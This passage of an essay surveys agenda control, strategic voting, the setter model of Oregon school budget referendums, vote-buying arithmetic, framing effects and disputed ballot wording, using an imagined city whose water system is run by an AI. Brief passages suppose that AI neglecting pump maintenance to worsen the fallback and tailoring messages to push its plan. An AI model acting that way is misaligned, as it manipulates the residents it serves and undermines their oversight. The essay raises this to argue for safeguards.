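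Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978) tested this in *Communication and Agenda Influence* with an experiment designed to encourage group discussion, which they called the "chocolate pizza design". The agenda was still the main factor in the outcome. This suggests that discussion alone won't protect a committee, though the result comes from the same research group as the earlier ones. What members talk about probably matters too, because those who discuss only the merits of small and large aircraft may never work out how the others will vote at the next stage.

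A later experiment gave the organiser a different kind of control. Plott and Merlob (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, studied groups of ten people who had to choose one of 15 options. An administrator wanted a particular option and knew part of what the members preferred, as a real one might from interviews and private conversations. The administrator could not bribe anyone or change the list of options, but could organise the decision:

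1. The administrator divided the members between two subcommittees and appointed the chairpersons.
2. Each subcommittee received some of the options and a fallback.
3. Each subcommittee chose one option by majority rule.
4. The whole group voted between the two winners.

The groups tended to choose the administrator's target, as the theory predicted. In the 11-member club, for example, a chairperson who wants small aircraft can ask three supporters of small aircraft and two supporters of large aircraft to choose between small aircraft and a mixed fleet. Small wins by 3 to 2. The other six members choose between large aircraft and the old fleet, and they pick large because nobody wants to keep the old fleet. The whole club then chooses small over large by 7 to 4. Every member has voted honestly, and a majority has decided each stage.

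Plott and Merlob report that participants thought the process was fair. They add that a group might strongly reject such a process if it understood the purpose and consequences. A proposer therefore cannot rely on participants' satisfaction to show that a procedure was fair. The method also depends on keeping the subcommittees apart, so that members cannot form coalitions or coordinate votes between them. The chocolate pizza experiment does not show whether free discussion between the subcommittees would defeat the method, because its agenda worked through the order of elimination.

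The political scientist William Riker coined the term "heresthetics" for the art of political manipulation through means such as strategic voting and control of agendas and amendments. For example, a chairperson can win by reordering the votes, without changing anyone's preferences. Riker also stressed the role of language, so his idea is broader than arranging procedures. Plott and Merlob, who concentrate on how an organisation divides its work, prefer to call their version "committee karate".

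### McKelvey's theorem

Richard McKelvey proved that majority-vote cycles are the normal case when options differ in several respects at once, as fleets do in number, size, age and cost. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), he showed that a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any option to almost any other.

The theorem applies to majority voting over a space with more than one dimension. It requires that small changes in an option produce only small changes in how much a voter likes it, and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. McKelvey showed that, under these conditions, an agenda of pairwise votes can lead even to an option that everyone likes less than some available alternative.

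If the options instead vary along a single line, such as the number of aircraft, and each member likes a number less the further it is from their favourite, the middle member's favourite beats every rival in a pairwise vote. No order of such votes can then defeat it. A city that held a series of votes on only the maximum household cut would therefore be safer from cycles than one that voted on packages of cuts, prices and exemptions. But even on a single dimension, a proposer can gain by offering one take-it-or-leave-it plan against a bad fallback.

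Riker doubted, because of results like these, that there is any coherent "will of the people". That conclusion is too strong where a Condorcet winner exists. If there is no such winner, the theorem proves only that a suitable series of votes exists. That series might be very long, and members might notice that their votes were leading to something few of them wanted.

Feld, Grofman and Miller argue that, with agendas of reasonable length, a proposer can lead the group further from the middle when the "yolk" is larger. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the voters' favourite points in half. When opinions are spread fairly evenly around a centre, the yolk is small and the proposer will find it hard to move the group far.

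The theorem also doesn't explain how an agenda forms. *Equilibrium Agenda Formation* (Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, 2001) treats the agenda as forming in equilibrium, and finds that this can yield sharp predictions where the earlier theorems suggested chaos. Members who can add their own options are in a better position than those who can only respond to the chairperson's list.

### Voters who look ahead

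Strategic voters consider where each vote will lead and may support an option they like less in order to get a better final result. In the three-voter cycle, strategic voting changes the outcome of every agenda.

| Order of votes | Result if voters are sincere | Result if voters look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| B against C, then the winner against A | A | C |
| C against A, then the winner against B | B | A |
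| A against B, then the winner against C | C | B |

When the agenda begins with B against C, the winner then faces A. Voter 2 likes B best, but she can see that B would lose to A, her last choice, while C would beat A. She therefore votes for C in the first vote and gets her second choice. A chairperson who prefers A to B and B to C, and who sets this agenda in the mistaken belief that everyone will vote sincerely, ends up with her last choice.

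If the chairperson knows that voters look ahead, she can still get A by starting with C against A. Strategic voting hurts her when she doesn't expect it, or when the rules prevent her from choosing the order that suits it. To vote strategically, voters must also know the rest of the agenda and have a good idea of one another's rankings. Members of a small club may know these things, but residents of a large city usually do not.

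Political scientists once thought that strategic voting considerably reduced a chairperson's power. In *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987) objected that this conclusion rested on one type of agenda, the amendment agenda, in which two options are put to a vote and the winner faces the next option. Actual agendas often take other forms, notably in the United States Congress. When they included all the types that common parliamentary practice allows, the agenda had more influence on the outcome, even when everyone voted strategically. They also proved theorems about the limits of that influence.

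### A proposer who adapts to each vote

Voters can plan more easily with a printed agenda than when the proposer waits for each result before deciding what to offer next. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models the second case, assuming that the proposer and the voters both look ahead. The proposer has a fixed number of rounds. In each round she offers a replacement for the current policy, and a majority accepts or rejects it. The policy that survives the final round takes effect.

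Their example has four policies, W, X, Y and Z, which the proposer prefers in that order. Z is the current policy. Three voters can have these rankings:

| Voter | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | Z, W, X, Y |
| 2 | X, Y, Z, W |
| 3 | Y, Z, W, X |

Policy Y beats Z, X beats Y, and W beats X, each by two votes to one. Sincere voters would therefore follow the proposer from Z to Y, then to X, and finally to W, even though all three of them prefer Z to W.

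Voters who look ahead end up in the same place if there are three rounds. To see why, start from the end:

1. If Z is still in place for the last round, the proposer offers Y, and voters 2 and 3 accept it.
2. With two rounds left, voters know that refusing Y now means getting Y at the end. Accepting it lets the proposer replace it with X. Voters 1 and 2 prefer X to Y, so they accept.
3. With three rounds left, refusing Y leads to X, while accepting it leads to W. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they accept.

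The proposer gets Y with one round, X with two and W with three. All the voters could gain by agreeing to keep Z, but the agreement would break down in the last round, when voters 2 and 3 could do better by taking Y. Discussion will not solve this problem unless it leads to an enforceable promise.

In this example, a fixed amendment agenda would limit the damage. If the proposer had to announce the whole sequence beforehand, voters who looked ahead would hold her to X. Because she can respond to each result, she gets W instead, even though she cannot bind herself to any later offer.

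Ali and colleagues prove that a proposer with enough rounds always gets her favourite policy, whatever the starting point, if and only if the problem is "manipulable", meaning that for every policy except her favourite, there is another that both she and a majority strictly prefer. The standard model of policy choice almost always meets this condition when policies have at least three dimensions. A proposer can also make a problem manipulable by adding payments to a policy, and three rounds are then enough under simple majority rule.

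If voters rejected a plan, the water system in the imagined city might offer one that gave the hill districts a credit on their bills, and then one that gave tenants a credit. Each offer could win a majority. The system could prepare new offers much faster than residents could study them, although the theorem's result takes only a few rounds and does not depend on speed.

The model assumes a single proposer and voters who can foresee how the remaining rounds will go, which is a demanding assumption for a public vote. The model also depends on a deadline. Ali and colleagues cite earlier work in which negotiations can continue indefinitely and the possibility of reopening any decision severely constrains the proposer. The proposer does best with a moderate number of rounds and a fixed end, so she has an incentive to invent a deadline where none exists, though a drought may provide a real one.

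### Protection against the agenda can help special interests

If every order of votes gave the same result, the proposer would gain nothing by choosing the order. Anesi and Yu (2025), in *No Way Out*, argue that this protection has a drawback. A committee is immune to changes in its agenda only if there is always a Condorcet winner, even after members learn from experience and revise their opinions. They prove that under exactly this condition, an interest group can never harm its long-term prospects by getting its policy adopted once.

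Their three-period example also applies to the water supply. Suppose residents would choose the equal cut in the first summer, see how it worked, and then choose the graduated cut in the next two. A group that favours the graduated cut could impose it in the first summer instead. The group hopes to have the graduated cut in at least two of the three summers, but a bad early experience could turn residents against that policy.

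If there is always a Condorcet winner, the group still gets its two summers of the graduated cut. The equal cut was the winner at the start, so it still beats every other untried policy. After a summer of the graduated cut, residents must therefore choose either that policy again or the equal cut. If they choose the graduated cut, the group has its two summers. If they choose the equal cut, they enter the third summer having tried both policies once, as they would have without interference, and so they choose the graduated cut. Without a Condorcet winner, residents might choose other policies in both later summers, and the group would get one less summer of the graduated cut than if it had not intervened.

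The proof assumes that trying one policy changes people's opinion of that policy only. In practice, a summer of graduated cuts might also teach residents something about equal cuts, such as how much water their gardens use. The theorem also does not cover how easily a group can get its policy adopted in the first place. A city that strictly controls trial schemes could have a stable majority and still give special interests little to exploit. Anesi and Yu do show that a neutral order of votes is not enough, because under their assumptions a proposer who cannot gain from reordering the ballot can still gain from securing a trial.

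## Take-it-or-leave-it referendums on Oregon school budgets

The flying club's agenda relied on a series of votes, but a proposer can also gain from a single vote. If nobody else can put a plan on the ballot, voters must choose between the proposer's plan and the fallback. Oregon's school boards held this power for decades, and economists have used the state's records to estimate how much the boards gained from it.

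Romer and Rosenthal (1978) set out the theory in *Political resource allocation, controlled agendas, and the status quo*. It is usually called the setter model, after their term for the proposer, the "agenda setter". They assume that the proposer wants the largest budget he can get, though not necessarily out of greed. A school superintendent may sincerely believe that the town needs better schools.

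### The largest budget that can pass

Suppose that each voter has an ideal budget and dislikes a budget more the further it is from that ideal, whether above or below. Let *m* be the ideal of the median voter, who stands in the middle when voters line up by the budget they want. Let *q* be the fallback and *x* the proposal. If an indifferent voter votes yes, the median voter accepts *x* whenever it is at least as close to her ideal as the fallback is:

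|*x* − *m*| ≤ |*q* − *m*|

When the fallback is below *m*, the largest budget that meets this condition is 2*m* − *q*, which is as far above her ideal as the fallback is below it. Everyone who wants a larger budget than she does also votes yes, so the proposal passes. If her ideal is 100, the limits are as follows.

| Fallback | Largest budget that passes | Excess over the median voter's ideal |
|---|---|---|
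| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 80 | 120 | 20 |
| 60 | 140 | 40 |
| 0 | 200 | 100 |

If the fallback is 120, no larger budget can win a majority, and the proposer does best to keep the 120.

In every row, the median voter is exactly as well off as she would have been under the fallback. Her veto guarantees her only that much, and the proposer takes the whole benefit of agreement. A budget of 100 would beat 140 if a rival could put it on the ballot, but only the proposer can do that, so the voter cannot get 100 by rejecting 140.

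Romer and Rosenthal conclude that most voters may be better off if the proposer can raise some tax without asking them, a result they call seemingly perverse. With a fallback of zero, he can get voters to approve up to 200. If the law lets him levy 80 without a vote, the fallback rises to 80 and the most they will approve falls to 120.

The exact formula assumes that voters dislike a budget that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount. This is doubtful when the fallback is a closed school. A parent whose ideal budget is 100 may still prefer 250 to no school. Romer and Rosenthal's general result is that when the fallback is below the median voter's ideal, lowering it further never reduces the largest budget that can pass. This result requires only that each voter has one ideal budget and likes other budgets less as they move further above or below it.

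### Uncertainty and second attempts

A proposer who does not know *m* risks asking for too much. Suppose the fallback is 60 and the median among those who turn out is equally likely to be 90 or 110. A budget of 120 passes in both cases. A budget of 160 passes only if the median is 110, and if it fails the proposer gets 60, so asking for 160 brings him 110 on average. If only one vote is held, he should ask for 120.

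If the rules allow a second vote, he can ask for 160 first without risking the fallback, and ask for 120 only if voters reject that. He then gets 140 on average.

Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, extended their model to uncertain turnout and series of elections. As Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) summarise the result in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, a proposer who wants the highest budget on average will plan a series of successively smaller requests if each citizen turns out with a fixed probability.

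The model assumes that voters ignore the possibility of another vote. If they consider it, the proposer can lose his advantage. In the example, voters whose median is 110 would reject 160 if they expected an offer of 120 to follow, because 120 is closer to that median. He would then get no more than 120. Voters gain from waiting only if they believe that he will make a lower offer, so he has a reason to insist that each offer is final.

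### Fallbacks fixed in 1916

Oregon's constitution let each school district levy a certain amount without a vote. In Romer and Rosenthal's slightly simplified account, this amount was a base tied to the district's spending in 1916, increased by 6% for every year since. By 1971 the base had grown to about 25 times its original size, but a district with a base of zero could levy nothing without a vote. According to Education Week (1989), 100 of the state's 303 districts still had no tax base and had to ask voters for money every year.

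These rules help researchers because boards could not choose their fallbacks, and the fallbacks varied widely for reasons that had little to do with current budgets. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, sum up two findings from earlier work on Oregon:

- Districts that held no referendum spent over 99% of what they could levy without one.
- Districts with fallbacks too low to keep the schools open spent about 15% more per student than districts whose fallbacks were just high enough.

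Ladha and colleagues found a similar gap among 111 districts that held votes for the 1971–72 school year. They estimated that schools were at risk of closing if the fallback was below about $211 per student. Boards with a fallback just below this level proposed budgets 14.3% higher than boards with one just above it, after controlling for family income, the cost to taxpayers and the number of students per family. The standard error implies a range of roughly 4% to 25%. Because the comparison is between fallbacks that would close schools and fallbacks that would barely keep them open, it probably understates the gap between boards facing closure and boards whose fallback was close to the budget voters wanted.

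Boards also benefited from voters' ignorance of state aid, which averaged $229 per student, while first proposals averaged $957. Ladha and colleagues estimate that voters overlooked about 97% of the aid, which let boards spend it on top of the budgets voters would otherwise have approved and raised proposals by roughly 30%. The aid was also part of the fallback, so voters who overlooked it thought rejecting a budget would be worse than it was. The estimate comes from a model of budgets and votes rather than from interviews, but it suggests that a proposer can gain when voters underestimate the fallback.

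### Asking the same question again

Voters in 69 of the 111 districts approved the first proposal. Another 25 districts passed a budget at the second vote, 13 at the third and four at the fourth. The theory predicts that boards will ask for less after a defeat, but they barely reduced their requests. Of the 42 that lost the first vote, 16 asked for the same amount again and three asked for slightly more. Only ten cut their request by more than 2%.

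Ladha and colleagues suggest that boards expected a more favourable electorate at the next vote. They cite a Michigan school district where voters rejected a budget and then passed an identical one. More women with school-age children had turned out for the second vote. As closure approaches, people it would hurt have a stronger reason to vote, and some opponents may change their minds. If so, resubmitting the same budget can work better than making it more attractive to voters.

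Threatening to close schools did not always persuade voters. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters Threaten District Closures* (1985), the board in Sandy, Oregon, cut $114,000 from its budget after repeated defeats and warned that schools would close unless voters approved a $2.2 million property tax. The tax would have cost the average homeowner an extra $14. Voters rejected it by 35 votes, and the schools closed three days later. The board then scheduled another vote on the same request.

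Sandy's voters had reasons that the setter model leaves out. The mayor said many could not afford the tax after four of the town's six lumber mills shut down. Some parents said voting against the levy was their only way to object to what teachers taught. When citizens have one vote a year on a single sum of money, they may use it to express any grievance, and a board that loses the vote cannot easily tell which one to address.

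A proposer who loses may also try to change who votes. Garrett and McCubbins (2008), in *When Voters Make Laws*, note that officials can choose an election date when turnout is likely to favour them. They also describe a hospital district near San Diego that lost two bond votes in 2006, the later one with about 65% support when it needed two thirds. The district then considered extending its boundaries to include residents who would presumably be more willing to support the bonds.

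### The safety net of 1987

In May 1987, 55.5% of Oregon's voters approved a constitutional amendment intended to prevent school closures, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Limits on School District Property Taxes, Measure 2 (May 1987)*. The amendment let a district whose request failed keep levying the amount voters had last approved. In the earlier example, if last year's budget was 95 and the median voter's ideal is 100, the amendment raises the fallback from 0 to 95 and lowers the largest budget that can pass from 200 to 105.

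Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter?*, used the change to test the setter model. Before 1987 the fallback was often zero or very low, but from 1987 to 1990 a safety net kept it at or above the previous year's spending in dollars. They found that the safety net sharply limited boards' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

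This finding and the earlier gap of about 15% both support the prediction that a worse fallback helps the proposer, and they reinforce each other because the comparisons have different weaknesses. Districts with low fallbacks may have differed from other districts in unmeasured ways. Comparing the same districts before and after the reform avoids part of that problem, but Oregon's economy was also changing.

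Before 1987, voters had closed schools nine times in 11 years. The safety net let them refuse an increase without closing schools, and in many districts they did. The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* reported in September 1987 that 37 of 304 districts, with about 15% of the state's public school students, were relying on it. Critics called the amendment a "safety noose". In Hillsboro, voters rejected a $2.5 million levy, so the district cut 50 teachers and all funding for sports.

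The protection also weakens over time, because the safety net is fixed in dollars and doesn't rise with costs. If costs rise by 4% a year, a frozen budget of 100 buys only about as much after three years as 89 did at the start. If the median voter still wants what 100 used to buy, the proposer can then win approval for a budget worth 111 at the original prices. A city that protects a water rule with a fixed payment or a fixed supply would have to adjust the payment for costs or the supply for population.

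In May 1989, Oregonians voted 58.9% to 41.1% against giving districts new permanent tax bases, which could have grown by up to 6% a year without further approval (Ballotpedia, *Oregon Ballot Measure 1 (May 1989)*). Romer and Rosenthal's argument for letting a board levy some tax without a vote was weaker by then, since the safety net already prevented closures and the annual vote gave residents control over increases. The next year, voters capped local property taxes through Measure 5, which changed how Oregon paid for its schools (Education Week, 2003).

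### New York as a check

In New York, by contrast, a district whose budget failed could adopt a "contingency" budget that paid teachers and kept schools open, though it might have to drop activities such as interschool sports. Romer and colleagues studied 544 districts outside the cities in the 1975–76 school year. The setter model predicts that boards will have little room to ask for more than the median voter wants when the fallback is this high.

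Voters rejected the first proposal in 142 districts. Of the 120 boards that tried again, 65 succeeded, and 60 districts eventually adopted contingency budgets. Spending in these 60 districts did not differ significantly from spending in the others once Romer and colleagues allowed for factors such as income. Boards that asked for more than similar districts lost votes. In an average district, asking for 11% more lowered the expected yes vote from 53.4% to 49.8%.

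In districts with fewer than 3,000 students, first proposals received an average of 63.9% of the vote, compared with 49.9% in districts with more than 6,000. A board that always asks for the most voters will accept should win narrowly, so boards in large districts may have asked for budgets closer to that limit. But larger districts also tend to have more varied voters, and Romer and colleagues conclude that this accounts for most of the effect of size. They could not measure the fallback (contingency) budget in districts that passed their budgets, so the New York data provide only weak evidence about its effect, though they are good evidence that larger requests reduce support.

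### Proposals that buy a majority

School budgets set one level of spending for everybody, but a proposal can also benefit some voters at the expense of others. Majority voting counts how many people gain or lose without measuring how much. If 51 of 100 voters gain 1 each and the other 49 lose 10 each, the proposal passes even though the voters together lose 439 (490 − 51). If the plan only transfers money, the proposer can keep that 439.

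A proposer who knows each voter's position can find the majority that is cheapest to win over. Suppose the water system in the imagined city proposes a rule that would cost 100 residents money compared with the fallback. The first would lose $1, the second $2, and so on up to $100. The system can add a credit to anyone's bill, and a resident votes yes if the credit covers her loss.

If the system knows only the general spread of losses, it can offer everyone the same credit. It needs $51 each to win 51 votes, which costs $5,100. If it knows each resident's loss, it can pay the first 51 residents exactly what they would lose:

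1 + 2 + 3 + … + 51 = $1,326

Exact knowledge reduces the cost by about three quarters. The other 49 residents, whom the rule hurts most, receive nothing and lose a total of $3,724.

Winning a majority costs even less when the fallback is bad. If the fallback becomes $20 worse for everyone, the first 20 residents prefer the new rule or are indifferent without a credit, so the system needs to pay only the next 31, at a total cost of $496. If the fallback becomes $51 worse, the system pays nothing.

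The majority is so narrow that the vote would be tied if one supporter changed sides. The proposer can guard against errors by paying a few more people, such as residents 52 to 55, who would add $214 to the original bill. The plan costs the 49 losers $3,724 in total, so they have a strong reason to win over a single supporter. But they would have to find one another first, and they cannot put a fairer plan on the ballot.

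Credits given to named residents would look like bribes. A formula based on meter size, floor area and the age of the pipes could pick out nearly the same people and look neutral. Residents who compared their bills might notice the pattern, but many would have no reason to complain.

### What a veto is worth

A veto is valuable when the fallback is close to what most people want. Voters can then reject a bad plan without losing much, so a proposer who needs a majority has to stay close to the median voter's ideal. A veto is less reliable for plans that divide gains and losses among voters, because even a good fallback protects only those whose votes the proposer needs.

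When voters face a bad fallback if they reject a plan, a veto protects them only against something even worse, and their approval is poor evidence that they like the plan. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with three voters who must decide whether to replace an old bridge. A highway department that wants to spend as much as possible can win approval for a more expensive bridge when the old one is in worse condition, even though cost-benefit analysis would suggest that the old bridge's condition doesn't affect the best size for a new one, provided a new one is worth building. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority will approve spending more than any of the three voters would prefer.

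Romer and Rosenthal applied the same reasoning to "sunset" laws, which end a public programme unless legislators renew it. These laws are meant to cut waste, but they can strengthen an agency if nobody is willing to let its programme end.

A veto protects voters least when the proposer can worsen the fallback. The setter model assumes that the law sets the fallback and the proposer can't change it. But if the highway department also maintains the old bridge, it can neglect repairs and then ask for more money. A proposer who lowers the fallback from 60 to 0 raises the largest budget he can pass from 140 to 200. The median voter's loss then rises from 40 to 100 whether she votes yes or no, so her veto no longer secures even the original fallback.

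An AI system that runs the pumps could do this by postponing maintenance until the equal cut was no longer feasible. The city's own engineers could expose a false forecast of what would follow a no vote, but they could not quickly repair the damage from real neglect. So the city would also need to put the fallback beyond the system's control.

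## Framing effects in experiments, on ballots and in an annulled Swiss vote

A proposer who cannot change the fallback can still choose how to describe it. In *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two government programmes to fight a hypothetical disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme had a certain result and the other was a gamble. One group of 152 students read how many people each programme would save, and another 155 read how many would die.

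| Wording | Certain programme | Chose it | Gamble | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 72% | One-third chance that all 600 are saved, two-thirds chance that nobody is | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 22% | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 do | 78% |

Both groups had the same choice, because if 200 of the 600 are saved, 400 die. Yet support for the certain programme differed by 50 percentage points between the groups. Most people preferred a sure gain to a gamble, but preferred a gamble to a sure loss.

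Researchers disagree about whether the students read the two descriptions as equivalent. The psychologist David Mandel found in 2014 that many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and that the effect disappeared when he wrote "exactly 200". If he is right, some of the students drew a reasonable conclusion from incomplete wording. A ballot paper can reduce both problems by giving exact figures and describing each outcome both ways, such as telling people who use little water that they would lose 10% of their supply and keep 90%.

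### Stressing one consideration over another

Most political framing uses descriptions that are not equivalent. A campaigner can present the graduated water cut as protection for the hill districts or as a penalty on large families. Both descriptions may be true, but they draw attention to different effects.

Researchers often represent a person's opinion of a proposal as a weighted sum, in which *v* is her judgement of each effect and *w* is the weight she gives it:

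opinion = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …

Suppose a resident rates the benefit to the hill districts at +3 and the burden on large families at −2. If she gives the first a weight of 0.7 and the second 0.3, her opinion of the rule is 2.1 − 0.6 = +1.5, and she votes yes. If a leaflet about large families reverses the weights without changing either rating, her opinion becomes 0.9 − 1.4 = −0.5, and she votes no.

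A resident who changes her mind in this way has not necessarily made a mistake, since the leaflet may have reminded her of something important. Such framing is therefore harder to regulate. An inspector can use arithmetic to confirm that "keep 90%" and "lose 10%" mean the same thing, but cannot calculate how much weight a resident should give to large families.

### Conversations between people who have seen different frames

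In 2003 the political scientists James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson tested whether conversation protects people from this kind of framing. About 260 participants read articles on a proposal to limit money in election campaigns. One version stressed that the limits might restrict free speech, and another stressed that they might reduce the influence of special interests. Some participants then gave their opinions without talking to anyone. Others first talked in small groups, where members had either all read the same version or read different ones.

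The articles influenced people who had no discussion and, to a similar degree, those who talked only with people who had read the same version. The effect disappeared in the mixed groups. It had also faded among the other participants when Druckman and Nelson questioned them again ten days later. This fading would help voters only if the proposer stopped sending messages well before polling day.

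Druckman (2004) ran a larger experiment on equivalent descriptions, with 580 participants and four problems, including the disease problem. Some participants saw a single description and answered alone. Others also saw the opposite description, and still others discussed the problem in groups whose members had started with either the same description or different ones. Framing effects were strong among people who saw one description and answered alone. Seeing the opposite description largely removed them, as did discussion in mixed groups. Discussion among people who had all started with the same description was less effective.

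In both experiments, conversation helped most when it introduced a frame that some participants had not seen. If the water system sends every household the same leaflet, neighbours who discuss it may mostly repeat it to one another. Private messages could make their conversations more varied, because one neighbour may have read about fairness and another about bills. But the frames in Druckman and Nelson's articles pushed readers in opposite directions, whereas the system's messages would all favour its plan. Residents who compared them might learn that the system was tailoring its case, but they would still not have heard the case against the plan.

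The conversations were short, the participants had little at stake, and the researchers made sure that each mixed group included people who had seen each frame. In ordinary life people often talk to friends who share their views and read the same news. An assembly chosen by lot has an advantage here because its members come from different parts of the population.

### Who frames the assembly's task

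Aubin Calvert and Mark Warren argued in 2014 that small deliberative bodies can overcome framing effects if their organisers design them to do so. A frame is most harmful when it is so familiar that people do not recognise it as one choice among several. Assemblies have time to find and question such frames. Their members can bring different experiences, hear witnesses who disagree about what the problem is, and ask a facilitator to reopen a question the group has taken for granted.

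This remedy depends on the organisers, who have also framed the assembly's task. Barisione (2012), in *Framing a Deliberation*, points out that organisers choose which viewpoints to admit, define the alternatives and decide which parts of an issue to emphasise. They can list as many arguments for a policy as against it and still favour one side, if all the arguments define the problem in the same way. His examples include a French citizens' conference on genetically modified crops, where the organisers' framing tended to focus discussion on national competition.

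Barisione examines Tomorrow's Europe, a 2007 Deliberative Poll that brought 367 people from 27 countries to Brussels for two days. Opposition to raising the retirement age fell from 66% to 42%, and the share of correct answers to nine factual questions about European affairs rose from 39% to 55%. Participants may have changed their minds about retirement because they heard good arguments for working longer. They may also have done so because the event presented pensions as a problem that called for reform, which made a higher retirement age look like the responsible answer.

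The poll cannot separate these explanations, and Barisione says that would take an experiment. He also chose, out of dozens of questions, the one on which opinion had moved most, so the 24-point fall is weak evidence of how much opinion usually moves at such events. His criticism of the setting does not depend on the size of the shift. The European Commission had policy aims of its own, such as controlling budgets, and he thinks a fairer event would have treated it as one interested party among others.

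His remedy is to give participants rival frames as well as rival arguments, and to let them redefine the issue as they go. In the imagined city, an assembly might hear ten arguments for the graduated cut and ten for the equal one. All 20 would rest on the assumption that households must use less water. With a rival frame, members would ask how much water the network loses through leaks, or why a bottling plant has a guaranteed supply.

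Citizens' juries that follow the method of the Jefferson Center, an American organisation, have a partial safeguard in an advisory committee of four to ten people with different views. The committee helps to identify the key issues and comments on the jury's task, agenda and witnesses but, as Barisione notes, it can only advise. The city would protect its residents better if opponents of the plan could add a question and call a witness without the operators' consent.

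Barisione calls it manipulation when organisers deliberately bias a deliberation without the participants' knowledge. But he thinks an unintended frame can be just as worrying, because it may be so familiar that nobody notices it, including the organisers. So showing that the water system did not intend to mislead would not be enough. If its designers told it to reduce household demand, it might never propose repairing the pipes.

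### The title of Proposition 8

Voters in a referendum may read only a title and a short summary before voting. Supporters of California's Proposition 8 of November 2008, which banned same-sex marriage, wanted its title to call it a "limit on marriage". The state's attorney general, Jerry Brown, instead chose wording that described it as eliminating the right of same-sex couples to marry. LAist reported that supporters complained this would bias voters towards no.

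A Field Poll taken before the vote gave them some grounds for complaint. According to the blog Box Turtle Bulletin (2008), the wording mainly affected the 30% of likely voters who did not already know about the measure. Of these, 58% opposed it when it was described as eliminating a right, and 42% when it was described as a limit on marriage. A 16-point difference among 30% of voters amounts to about five points across the electorate.

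An experiment by Hastings and Cann found a similar effect. The Journalist's Resource reports that about 39% of participants voted for a ban on same-sex marriage under the title "Eliminate the Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry", and slightly more than 50% under the title "Protect Marriage". Participants could abstain, as voters can in a real election.

Proposition 8 still passed under the title its supporters had opposed, by 52.24% to 47.76% according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 8, Same-Sex Marriage Ban Initiative (2008)*. The margin might have been wider under the supporters' own title, but nobody can check, because every voter saw the same ballot. After a long and expensive campaign, far more people must have known about the measure by November.

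The political scientists Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan tested whether campaign information reduces the effect of a ballot measure's wording. In the summer of 2010, they surveyed 6,101 Americans about two measures, one on same-sex marriage and one on public funding for abortion. They randomly varied the description of each measure and showed some participants endorsements from well-known interest groups. The wording alone could change enough votes to affect a result, but the endorsements greatly reduced this effect.

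People who know which groups support a measure can often work out what it does without relying on the title. But few people look for more information themselves. In a smaller experiment in 2012, Burnett and Kogan put a prominent link to the full text directly below the summary, and only 6% of participants clicked on it.

Their results are more worrying for votes on an AI system's actions than for votes on marriage. Parties, churches and newspapers told Californians what they thought of Proposition 8. Such groups are unlikely to campaign over a change to the pressure settings in one district, so residents would depend mainly on the ballot text. The more questions a city puts to the vote, the fewer will attract a campaign, and the more power the person who writes the text will have.

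### Who writes the question

Ballot wording can still be disputed when an elected official writes it. *Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before a Single Vote Is Cast*, an article from the conservative news site The Daily Signal, describes a later dispute in California over a voter identification measure. The original text said the measure "establishes additional voter identification and citizenship verification requirements". Attorney General Rob Bonta's version said it "prohibits citizens from voting unless they present government-issued identification". A judge in Sacramento sided with Bonta's office, and the campaign appealed. Bonta's version states what happens to people who do not meet the requirements described in the original, so checking for factual errors may not be enough to settle which version is fairer.

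Britain's independent Electoral Commission assesses referendum questions before a vote. In 2015 the government planned to ask "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with the answers Yes and No. The Commission interviewed members of the public about the question and consulted campaigners and academics. People found the question easy to understand, but some saw it as biased towards staying because it mentioned only that outcome and attached the word "yes" to it.

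The Commission recommended adding "or leave the European Union" to the question and replacing Yes and No with "Remain a member of the European Union" and "Leave the European Union". The government accepted the change, and in June 2016 voters chose to leave by 51.9% to 48.1%. The research looked at whether people understood the question and thought it fair. It did not measure how people would vote with each version, so it cannot show whether the change affected the result.

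Testing of this kind can show that a question is confusing or lopsided, but it cannot define a policy that the question leaves undefined. "Leave" covered several possible relationships with the European Union, and voters could not choose among them. If a city asked residents whether to "keep" or "replace" the equal cut, the question would be balanced, but the city would still need to say what the replacement was.

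### The Swiss vote on married couples' taxes

A ballot question can be fair while the official information sent with it contains a false number. On 28 February 2016, Swiss citizens voted on a popular initiative from the Christian Democratic People's Party to end the "marriage penalty", the extra federal tax that some married couples pay compared with unmarried couples in the same position. The government opposed the initiative. Its official information for voters said that the penalty applied to about 80,000 two-earner couples and about 250,000 retired couples.

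Voters rejected the initiative by 50.8% to 49.2%, a margin of about 55,000 votes, although a majority of the cantons supported it. In June 2018 the government announced that the correct figure for working couples was about 454,000. Officials had left couples with children out of the earlier estimate. The total, including retired couples, rose from about 330,000 to 704,000.

In this case a political party made the proposal, and the government, which was defending the fallback, published a false number that made existing law look less harmful than it was. Oregon's school boards benefited from the opposite mistake, because voters who overlooked state aid thought the fallback was worse than it was. Voters need accurate information about the fallback whichever side the error helps.

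In April 2019 the Federal Supreme Court annulled the result, the first time a court had annulled a nationwide vote in the modern Swiss state. The Swiss constitution protects citizens' freedom to form an opinion and express it in a vote, and the court found that the government had violated this freedom. To decide whether to annul, the judges asked whether the error was serious and whether it could have affected the result. They considered the margin, the gravity of the error and its importance to the vote as a whole. The complainants did not have to prove that the error had changed the outcome.

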